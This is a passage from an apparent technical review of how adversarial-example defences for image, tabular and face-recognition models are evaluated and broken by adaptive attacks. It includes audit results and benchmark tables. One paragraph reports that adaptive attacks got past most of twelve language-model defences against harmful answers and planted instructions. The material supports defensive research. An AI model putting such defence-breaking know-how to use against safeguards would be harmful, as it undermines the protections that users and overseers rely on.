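| Margin in probabilities | 74%, size 15.06 | 63%, size 8.99 | 44%, size 3.22 |

Every method always succeeds with raw scores, but with probabilities the success rates differ by up to 30 points, and clamping does best. The gap is wider for the hardest target digit, where clamping succeeds 53% of the time and tanh 18%. The sizes in the second row are not comparable, because each average covers only the images on which that method succeeded.

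Clamping did no visible harm in this experiment, even though Carlini and Wagner used Adam, an optimiser with momentum. However, they ran 200,000 steps in total on each image, enough for a slow method to catch up, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that stop after 100 steps.

### A total budget combined with pixel bounds

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Together with the pixel bounds, it gives the permitted set

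$$\sum_i \lvert z_i - x_i \rvert \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le z_i \le 1.$$

Croce and Hein studied this set, mostly with a budget of 12, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. Earlier attacks projected each step onto the budget and then clipped the values to the pixel bounds. The result always satisfies both constraints but often leaves part of the budget unused.

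Suppose two pixels start at 0.8 and 0.4, the budget is 0.6, and a step adds 0.5 to each. Projecting onto the budget reduces both changes to 0.3. Clipping then stops the first pixel at 1, a change of 0.2, so the attack uses only 0.5 of its 0.6. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (1, 0.8), which uses the whole budget. In general, if a step would change pixel $i$ by an amount $a_i$ and the bounds leave room for at most $\gamma_i$ in that direction, the joint projection changes it by

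$$\max\left(0,\; \min(a_i - \lambda,\; \gamma_i)\right).$$

The same $\lambda$ applies to every pixel. It is zero if the clipped changes already fit the budget, and otherwise it is the value at which they use exactly the full budget. Finding $\lambda$ takes little more than sorting the pixels, so the exact method is about as fast as the approximate one.

In a simulation, the older method was most wasteful when a step changed fewer than about 50 values. SLIDE, an earlier attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes 31 values per step. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE and three other versions of PGD against two networks, testing each attack with both projections. The joint projection strengthened the attack in almost every case, although it helped the two older attacks only slightly.

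Their complete attack made a larger gain, leaving robust accuracy 1.4 to 11.7 points lower than SLIDE did on 11 of 12 networks with 100 steps. The new attack also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the projection. On the remaining network, which masks its gradients, SLIDE left robust accuracy at 33.3% and the new attack left it at 41.4%. A random search that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.2%, so the better projection did not overcome the misleading gradients.

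The complete attack also deliberately exceeds the budget, using three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the true budget for the rest. The most damaging inputs tend to lie on the edges of the permitted set, where an attack that stays inside may need many steps to find them, but they lie well inside the larger sets. This schedule did better than keeping to the true budget throughout, much as the penalty attack in the two-feature example benefited from leaving the permitted set.

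### Trained detectors as constraints

Bryniarski and colleagues tested selective and orthogonal steps, their two remedies for perturbation waste, on four defences that use a detector to reject suspicious images.

Each detector looks for a different sign of an attack. Honeypot plants decoy weaknesses in the classifier and flags images that exploit them. Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) inspects the classifier's internal responses. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which transforms the image first. The steganalysis detector examines differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

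Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label and escape detection while changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. The table gives success rates when the detector's threshold causes false alarms on 5% or 50% of clean images.

| Detector | Designers' own test | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
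| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

Neither orthogonal nor selective steps are always better. Orthogonal steps did much better against Honeypot at the stricter threshold, but against DLA they succeeded less than half as often as selective steps. This may have been because DLA's gradient was nearly parallel to the classifier's, which would let an orthogonal step make little progress. With a budget of 0.031 and 5% false alarms, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, so a comparison at that budget alone would have shown almost no difference between the methods.

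The jump from the designers' figures is weaker evidence about constraint handling, because Bryniarski and colleagues took those figures from the original papers and did not run a weighted penalty attack under the same conditions. The results show that the original tests were far too weak, but not how much of the improvement came from abandoning a weighted sum. For steganalysis, they also replaced the original classifier of pixel statistics with a small neural network, so that result applies to a variant of the published defence.

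### Credit applications and botnet traffic

The differences between ways of enforcing a constraint are largest in experiments on tabular data. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked one network that screens loan applications and another that detects traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. The botnet records have 756 features, of which the attacker can change 432, and 360 rules link those features or limit their values. One rule caps packet size at 1,500 bytes.

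The paper compared four attacks on 4,000 loan applications and 389 botnet records: ordinary PGD, PGD followed by a solver, its own version of PGD with penalty terms (C-PGD), and its own evolutionary search (MoEvA2). In the table, a valid record obeys all the rules and stays within the budget.

| Attack | Credit: valid | Credit: fools network | Credit: both | Botnet: valid | Botnet: fools network | Botnet: both |
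|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.90% | 97.48% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the botnet data, PGD fooled the network every time but produced no valid records. After the solver made every record valid, the network classified all of them correctly. MoEvA2 produced a valid record that fooled the network in every case. The network therefore had no robustness within this budget, but a tester using only the three gradient-based attacks would have reported that it was fully robust.

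With its penalties, C-PGD fooled the network much less often than PGD did on the botnet data, and it still produced no valid examples. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of rules, since each penalty adds its own gradient and many of these gradients conflict. The credit results also suggest a conflict. C-PGD achieved both validity and misclassification on only 9.85% of the applications, compared with the roughly 13.6% expected if the two were independent.

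Longer runs greatly improved MoEvA2's search on the botnet data but barely helped C-PGD, the penalty attack. Increasing C-PGD from 500 to 2,000 steps raised its success on credit data only from 8.88% to 10.75%, and its botnet success stayed at zero. MoEvA2 succeeded on 12.92% of botnet records after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and all of them after 1,000. The credit data had needed only 100 generations, so a tester who used that setting on the botnet data would have missed most of the successful attacks. The comparison does not give the two methods equal computing time.

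MoEvA2 needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradients. It succeeded on between 5.41% and 41.51% of records across four such models. An older attack that ignores the rules never succeeded on three of them, but it succeeded on 8.50% of phishing URLs on the fourth, where about 84% of its altered records happened to follow the rules. How much an attacker loses by ignoring the rules therefore depends on how easily ordinary changes break them.

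### Artificial rules as a defence

If rules can defeat an attack, a defender might add some. Simonetto and colleagues tried this by choosing pairs of important features that the attacker can change and adding a yes-or-no feature for each pair:

$$f_e(x) = [x_1 \ge m_1] \;\oplus\; [x_2 \ge m_2].$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two features' averages in the training data, and $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so $f_e$ is 1 when exactly one of the two features is at or above its average. A record is valid only if the added feature agrees with this formula. So an attacker who raises a loan amount from below average to above it, without changing the other feature, must also flip $f_e$.

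They retrained the models on the extended records and attacked them again:

| Model | Attack | Success without added rules | Success with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit network | C-PGD | 9.85% | 0% |
| Credit network | MoEvA2 | 97.48% | 80.43% |
| Botnet network | MoEvA2 | 100% | 0% |
| Credit forest | MoEvA2 | 41.51% | 19.73% |
| Botnet forest | MoEvA2 | 5.41% | 6.63% |

Retraining the networks on examples from MoEvA2, known as adversarial training, left MoEvA2 with a success rate of 85.20% on credit data and 0.8% on botnet data. By these figures, the artificial rules look as good as adversarial training.

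The test was only partly adaptive. The attacker knew the added features and rules and took them into account, but Simonetto and colleagues ran the same two algorithms as before and describe no change aimed at the new defence. An obvious change would be to compute every added feature from the original ones, as with the loan instalment, so that the artificial rules always hold. The attacker would then no longer spend effort satisfying those rules, though the defence could still help if the model made good use of the new features.

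C-PGD's formula includes a repair function for rules it cannot differentiate, which could have enforced the added constraints. But the study attributes C-PGD's complete failure to its inability to satisfy the constraints, so the repair function evidently did not enforce the added ones.

The search may also have needed more time. On the credit network, MoEvA2 took about 100 generations to reach a success rate against the defended models that it reached in 12 against the undefended one. The original botnet network looked fairly robust after 100 generations but fell completely after 1,000. If the added rules slowed the botnet search by a similar factor, 1,000 generations would have been too few. The zero result is evidence about this search at this budget, but much weaker evidence about attackers who know how the defence works.

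### A stronger gradient attack with the same penalty

C-PGD may have performed poorly because gradients are of little use under such rules, or because it used them badly. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested the second explanation with an attack called CAPGD. CAPGD keeps the penalty but halves its step size when progress stalls, uses momentum, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. After every step, a new repair operator recomputes any feature that a rule sets equal to a formula of other features.

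They also built a combined attack, CAA, which runs CAPGD, then MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed. The tests covered five types of neural network for tabular data (including TabTransformer, TabNet, VIME and STG) and four data sets: phishing URLs, credit applications, intensive-care patients and botnet traffic. The table shows robust accuracy for six of the twenty combinations of network and data set.

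| Data and network | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URLs, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% |
| Credit, VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Patients, TabNet | 79.7% | 76.0% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

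On the URL data, TabTransformer's accuracy was 91.9% under C-PGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. Both attacks had full access to the model and used the same budget and penalties. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every record that C-PGD or another gradient attack could break, and on 6,597 that neither could.

Some of this gap may come from C-PGD's step sizes. Its schedule starts at a tenth of the budget and divides the step by ten at intervals of about a seventh of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first 142 keep their full size. The 2024 comparison gave C-PGD and CAPGD ten steps each, which shortens the interval to a single step:

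$$\eta_k = \varepsilon \times 10^{-(1+k)}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 9.$$

If each step has length $\eta_k$, as is usual for PGD with this measure of distance, the ten steps together cover at most about 11% of the budget. CAPGD's first step is twice the budget. The schedule cannot be the only cause, since C-PGD also did badly on credit data with 1,000 steps in 2021. But a tester who saw only the 91.9% might have blamed the rules for a failure that came partly from the step size.

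### What per-step repair contributed

In an appendix to the 2024 study, Simonetto and colleagues removed CAPGD's components one at a time. Higher robust accuracy means that removing the component weakened the attack more.

| Data and network | Full CAPGD | No repair after each step | No start from original | No random start | No adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URLs, TabTransformer | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 34.6% |
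| Patients, TabNet | 10.2% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 17.5% | 42.3% |
| Credit, TabNet | 6.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Credit, VIME | 2.6% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 3.6% |

Removing the repair operator raised robust accuracy on all five networks for the credit data, by 3.9 to 24.1 points, but changed it by at most 0.2 points in either direction for the URL and patient data. This is probably because the operator only recomputes values that are fixed by equations, such as a loan's instalment. The URL rules are instead inequalities (a hostname cannot be longer than the whole URL) and conditions (a URL that contains "http" must also contain a slash).

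The credit result shows that enforcing constraints after every step does not always weaken an attack, since CAPGD became stronger when it did this. Its repair adjusts only the instalment and leaves the amount, rate and term where the gradient step put them. The clamps that stalled attacks in the earlier examples are different, because a clamp on saturation or on a shared limit often reverses part of the step. Before blaming clamping for a weak attack, a tester therefore needs to know which values the clamp changes and whether removing it strengthens the attack.

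Adaptive step sizes made the largest difference on the URL and patient data. Removing any one component still left CAPGD far stronger than C-PGD on the URL data, so no single change accounts for the 81-point gap. The experiment did not test removing momentum alone, so its contribution is unknown.

Repairing the record after every step can also conflict with keeping it within the budget. CAPGD projects onto the budget first and repairs afterwards, so the recomputed feature may take the record outside the budget. C-PGD's original formula repairs first, so the projection can break an equation that the repair has just restored. CAA checks the rules, the budget and the model's output together before it counts a success.

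### When an invalid record counts as a success for the defence

On the botnet data, CAPGD did not change the accuracy of any of the five networks. With 100 generations, MoEvA2 reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero and VIME's to 40.8%, while RLN's was still 94.0%. With 200 generations, VIME and RLN both fell below 40%, and with 1,000 they fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust at every search budget tried.

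Simonetto and colleagues count an invalid record as correctly classified, which makes an attack's failure to produce valid records easy to misread as robustness. PGD fooled the 2021 botnet network on every record, but none of the records were valid, so the network would have had 100% robust accuracy under this rule. The 2021 study reported validity and misclassification separately, which shows whether an attack failed to produce valid records or failed to fool the model.

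Gradient attacks were still useful on the other data. CAPGD usually finished in a few seconds, while MoEvA2 took about 50 seconds to three minutes. In a comparison of CAPGD, MoEvA2 and a second search method, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MoEvA2 succeeded on another 953. A tester who used just one of these two attacks would therefore have overstated robustness.

### Tabular foundation models

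*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which need no training on the task at hand. Developers pre-train such models on large numbers of synthetic tables. A user then supplies up to about 10,000 labelled records as context, and the model labels new records by comparing them with those. The attacker had full access to the model and its context but could alter only the record awaiting a label.

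| Data and model | No attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| Credit, TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| URLs, TabPFNv2 | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| URLs, TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| Patients, TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| Patients, TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

On the URL data, TabICL looks fairly robust under the gradient attack alone, and much more so than TabPFNv2. Adding the search reverses the order and lowers TabICL's robust accuracy to 20.2%. More gradient steps would probably not have revealed this, because varying the number of steps between 5 and 20 had little effect on the combined attack. Increasing the search from 50 to 200 generations, however, cut both models' robust accuracy on URLs by more than half. The results in the table use 100 generations.

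Attacks aimed at other models also show that these figures are not the worst case. Djilani and colleagues altered URL records to fool RLN, then gave the same records to TabICL. TabICL's accuracy fell to 17.5%, lower than under the direct attack. The direct attack had therefore failed to find damaging records that its own limits allowed.

The choice of attack matters even more when it helps build the defence. Djilani and colleagues hardened the models by replacing records in the context with adversarial versions, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They made these versions with either CAPGD or CAA, then tested each hardened model against both. The results for URLs were:

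| Model | Attack used for hardening | No attack | Tested with CAPGD | Tested with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | CAPGD | 95.6% | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| TabPFNv2 | CAA | 96.2% | 96.1% | 69.4% |
| TabICL | None | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| TabICL | CAPGD | 96.4% | 95.8% | 31.0% |
| TabICL | CAA | 97.3% | 97.0% | 75.6% |

Hardening TabPFNv2 with CAPGD, a gradient attack, raised its accuracy under that attack from 47.6% to 94.7%, but its accuracy under CAA by only 0.7 points. A tester who used CAPGD both to build the defence and to evaluate it would have reported near-complete success.

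Hardening with CAA produced larger gains against CAA, but the study did not design a further attack for the altered contexts. The 69.4% and 75.6% figures are upper bounds on robustness, measured with a strong general-purpose attack at its default settings. Before hardening, these models lost much of their apparent robustness when the search ran longer, so the hardened versions also need to be tested with a longer search.

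The comparison leaves out botnet traffic, where gradient attacks had failed most completely, because that dataset has 756 features and these models can handle only 500. It includes two models built from decision trees, on which CAPGD cannot run. On URLs, the search reduced the accuracy of one of them, XGBoost, from 97.4% to 16.3%.

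## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Researchers outside the team that designed the defence created the greyscale patch that did more damage than the clamping attack. Others have done such outside testing on a larger scale. They take defences whose designers reported success and attack them again within the limits the designers set for the attacker. Unlike the experiments on credit and botnet data, these audits rarely isolate one component of an attack, but they cover many defences and test claims that had already passed peer review.

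### The 2018 audit and gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers had argued, without a formal proof, that these defences withstood an attacker with full access. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking.

The defences masked gradients in three ways. Some contained a step, such as rounding, whose gradient is zero, undefined or wrong. Others changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The rest ran a long series of computations before classifying. The gradient through such a series is a product with one factor for each step, and it easily becomes too small or too large to be useful. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to more than 13,000.

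Five of the seven defences alter the image before classifying it. The table compares the accuracy their designers reported under attack with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. The rows use different images and budgets, so they cannot be compared with one another.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Reported | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
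| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | The same | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Crops it, reduces its colours, compresses it or rebuilds it from other pieces | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces it with a more probable image nearby | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces it with the closest image that a generator can produce | About 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |

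The input transformations included colour reduction and JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues defeated both with BPDA alone, using the identity function to approximate the gradient. The designers of random resizing had attacked only a small, fixed set of sizes and positions and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over random draws made the broader attack practical. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as a success.

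Adversarial training alone left 47% accuracy, but adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30% at the same budget. The designers had trained the network on examples from their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one. Their results already suggested that the attack was weak, because it left accuracy at 80% despite having full access to the defended model, while images made to fool a different model lowered accuracy to 67%.

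Defense-GAN shows that an inexact projection can be harder to attack than an exact one. The defence uses gradient descent to search for the image closest to the input among those its generator can produce, then classifies that image instead. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images that the generator could produce, which an exact projection would have left unchanged. But the search often misses the closest image, so the defence changed these images and the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images.

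The audit did not contradict the claims for the other two defences, which both use adversarial training and leave the input unchanged. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% compared with a claimed 16%.

### Thirteen defences tested after adaptive attacks became normal

Designers responded to results like these by testing more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers had run adaptive attacks on almost none of the defences audited in 2017. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. That year, Tramèr's group attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, most of which had already been tested adaptively, and lowered the accuracy of every one substantially below the published figure.

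The later attacks needed no new techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that worked on an earlier defence without checking whether it suited theirs. In one case, the designers' attack summed four loss terms with only one weight among them, so the search was unlikely to satisfy all four. A simpler attack reduced accuracy to zero without triggering the detector.

One of the thirteen defences is close to the frequency rule in the driving simulator. It keeps only the largest coefficients of an image's cosine transform. Its designers made adversarial images for the undefended classifier and showed that the filter removed their effect. When Tramèr and colleagues included the filter in the gradient calculation, their attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for a classifier with no defence.

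### ME-Net: an attack that followed one random draw at a time

ME-Net randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which assumes that the image's rows and columns share a few simple patterns. The classifier trains on the rebuilt images. Similar defences had already failed, but the ME-Net paper reported thorough tests and concluded that its defence was sound.

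Their main attack was PGD with BPDA, restarted several times. Each step computed the gradient for one random choice of deleted pixels. The next step used a different choice, under which the previous change might have no effect. Restarts don't fix this, because every run still uses only one random choice per step.

Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at every step. They also tested a version of ME-Net with adversarial training:

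| Model | Designers' attack, reproduced | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it weaker, as thermometer encoding had done.

The designers had also devised two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One found a harmful change to the rebuilt image and applied it to the original. The other restricted the gradient to broad patterns, which the reconstruction would tend to preserve. Both did worse than PGD with BPDA. Like the clamping attack in the driving simulator, they were adapted to the defence in a way that weakened the search.

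Some of ME-Net's robustness appears to be real. Tramèr and colleagues removed the deletion and reconstruction steps and attacked the classifier directly, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently given it somewhat more robust features. The audit therefore refutes the 35% figure but does not show that the idea is worthless.

### A noise test that standard attacks fail for different reasons

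*The Odds Are Odd*, another of the thirteen, screens inputs instead of altering them. It adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change, on the assumption that adversarial images are less stable than natural ones. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over class $i$. The defence computes

$$D_i(x) = m_i(x) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\delta}\, m_i(x + \delta),$$

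where $\delta$ is the noise, and rejects the image if the drop $D_i$ is too large for any class. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

The invented numbers below show why ordinary attacks fail this test. Suppose the defence rejects any drop above 2.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Made by PGD | 20 | 12 | 8 |
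| Made by an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Made by PGD, averaged over noise | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Matched to a natural image | 5 | 4 | 1 |

PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score, so that class ends up with a far larger lead than the top class has in natural images, and the lead can shrink by more when noise is added. An attack that minimises the change to the image stops as soon as the wrong class is ahead, so a little noise reverses the result. The designers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD's gradient over the noise. This made the wrong answer more stable, but PGD still maximised the lead.

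The original attack accounted for the defence's randomness but optimised the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective to matching the classifier's scores for a natural image of another class. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected it 17% of the time. A version of the defence that uses ten kinds of noise and needs more computation detected it 10% of the time. When they averaged the new objective over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate of false alarms on natural images.

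### Dummy classes and the limits of a standard test

Designers who want a standard test, rather than a new attack for each defence, usually choose AutoAttack, a group of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that AutoAttack substantially lowered the scores of many models that had seemed reliable. But it had already been applied to four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 audit, and it only partly broke two of them that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They concluded that no automatic tool could test every defence properly.

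A result from March 2026 supports them. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined defences that add a dummy class for each real class. During training, the classifier learns to put adversarial images of cats into a "dummy cat" class. In use, the defence reads "dummy cat" as "cat", so an attack that moves an image from "cat" to "dummy cat" achieves nothing.

AutoAttack tries to make some other class score higher than the true one. Suppose an image scores 5 for cat, 4 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. Lowering the cat score to 3 meets that goal, but dummy cat now has the highest score and the defence still answers "cat". A successful attack has to push another class above both:

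$$\max(z_{\text{cat}},\, z_{\text{dummy cat}}) \;<\; \max_{\text{other classes}} z_i.$$

Yu and colleagues attack both scores at once, giving more weight to the higher one. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three training methods combined with dummy classes.

| Training method | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | New attack, 100 steps | New attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
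| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

On the first model, the new attack reduced accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900, because the defence was built to withstand AutoAttack's objective. The error varied, however, from about 10 points with MART to 29 with PGD-AT.

### The same error in other fields

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying instructions planted by an attacker. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rates reported from the original tests were near zero for most of the 12.

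*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, October 2026) reported the same problem in defences that protect private training data. The attacker has full access to a face-recognition model and uses an image generator to reconstruct the faces of people in the model's training data. Researchers usually test these defences with one standard attack at its published settings, even when the defence changes the gradients that the attack relies on.

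Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss function and multiplied its initial learning rate by ten, but left the models and the image generator unchanged. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in the reconstructions, for one network type and one set of faces.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
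| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The undefended model also leaks more under the better attacks, so a fair comparison has to use the new figures for both the defended and undefended models. NegLS appeared to cut recognition by 72 points in the standard test, but the reduction is only 28 points when both models face the strongest attack. On a second set of faces, the new attacks raised recognition with NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

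Smith and colleagues applied these same changes to every model without designing an attack for each defence, so a tailored attack might recover more. They also found that the classifier used for scoring could hide leakage. The same reconstructions from one adversarially trained model scored 43.0% with the usual classifier and 90.1% with a more robust one.

### What an audit proves

One working attack refutes a designer's claim if it stays within the limits the designer stated. An attack outside those limits may reveal something useful, but it does not refute the claim, as Carlini and colleagues explain in their 2019 guidance.

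The auditor must also have attacked the right system. In the 2018 audit, Athalye and colleagues tested PixelDefend with a newer image model than the original, because a trained copy of the newer one was available, so their 9% result applies to a close variant. Tramèr and colleagues offered their adversarial images to the designers of all thirteen defences, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

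The re-measured accuracy is still only an upper bound on robustness. One of the thirteen defences, which uses adversarially trained detectors, kept 11% accuracy in one version and 37% in another. Tramèr and colleagues think a much stronger attack is unlikely, partly because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts improved theirs by only one percentage point. But they are judging from the attacks they tried, and someone else could still find a much stronger one.

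The share of defences broken is much harder to interpret, because auditors choose their targets and may prefer defences that look weak. They also have little reason to publish failed attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published audits tend to collect many defence failures with something in common.

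The two main audits limited this problem in different ways. Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that met their conditions, so seven of nine is the true rate for that group, but the group was very small and excluded defences with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas, left out near-duplicates and reported every result, so their thirteen out of thirteen does not come from selective reporting. However, the defences were not a random sample. The selection may even have favoured strong defences, since all thirteen had passed peer review and the auditors expected at least one to survive.

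Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. But their search for papers about defending against adversarial examples found 1,652 candidates, though they deliberately accepted many false positives. They narrowed these to 211 distinct defences with public code, and after spending a few hours on each, they could run the defences from only 46 papers. Audits therefore mostly cover defences with working code, which may differ in quality from the rest.

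Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) used the working defences to test whether AI agents could carry out audits automatically. In the final version of the study, a combination of their best agents broke 37% of the real defences, compared with 87% of simplified versions written for teaching. The 37% is not the defences' failure rate, because an agent may fail simply because it cannot make sense of untidy research code. A success is not a definitive break either, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

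Adversarial training has the best record in these audits, but it has drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists poor scaling to large models, lower accuracy on clean images and little protection against kinds of change that the training did not include.

### The objection that real attackers know less

Designers sometimes reply that audits assume an unrealistic attacker who has the defence's code, weights and settings. The designers of the input transformations made a similar argument, crediting much of their defence's strength to random choices that the attacker could not see. They also told Athalye and colleagues that the defence might be more robust against an attacker who did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from pieces of other images.

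That may be true, but the audit tested a different claim. Showing that a defence keeps 60% accuracy takes different evidence from showing that it keeps 60% accuracy as long as nobody learns how it rebuilds images. A designer who relies on the second claim should state what is secret and why it will stay secret. Carlini and colleagues give an example of a secret that would not, in which a defence adds the same random numbers to every output of a network. An attacker who can estimate the normal output can recover those numbers by subtracting the estimate from the observed output.

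To measure how much protection depends on secrecy, a designer can subtract the accuracy against an attacker who knows everything from the accuracy against one who lacks the secret but may query the system and try to recover it. The audited input transformations had zero accuracy against the attacker who knew everything, so any protection they offer would have to come from secrecy.

Attackers also often need less knowledge than the objection implies. The greyscale patch required only a rough idea of the colour rule. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defences for language models that look up documents, reports that an attacker who has only read the specification can defeat the first layer, a set of detectors with published thresholds.

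In one case from 2018, the attacker needed no knowledge of the detector being attacked. The detector measures how far an image lies from its neighbours inside the network. Its designers presented it as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence, and their own adaptive attack on it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these images, compared with 98% of unmodified ones.

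Some designers have no particular attacker in mind and want to know how badly a system can fail, so it doesn't matter to them whether a fully informed attacker is realistic. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker with full access can search for one directly.

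## Benchmarks of many patch defences, and defences with proofs

Benchmarks run the same set of attacks against many defences, whereas audits use an attack designed for each defence. Sharing attacks makes scores easier to compare, but most of the attacks then take no account of the defence. A large 2025 benchmark of patch defences for object detectors combined shared attacks with a smaller set of adaptive ones. It also included two certified defences, which have a proven minimum level of performance against every patch within stated limits.

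### Eleven defences and 94 patches

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences using 13 patch attacks and 11 detectors. They made 94 patches, nearly all meant to hide people from the detector, and put each into 1,000 photographs, giving 94,000 images. Eight of the attacks have a patch for every detector, and the other five have only six patches between them.

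The table gives average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the detectors, for the nine defences without proofs. The last column is the worst score for any combination of patch and detector.

| Defence | What it looks for | No patch | Patches, average | Patches, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.70% | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | Blocks that a network rebuilds badly | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
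| PAD | Segments that do not fit their surroundings | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a trained detector | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class of object | 92.69% | 63.12% | 26.59% |
| SAC | Patches, using a trained segmenter | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Jedi | Regions of high entropy | 87.86% | 58.85% | 18.96% |
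| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% |
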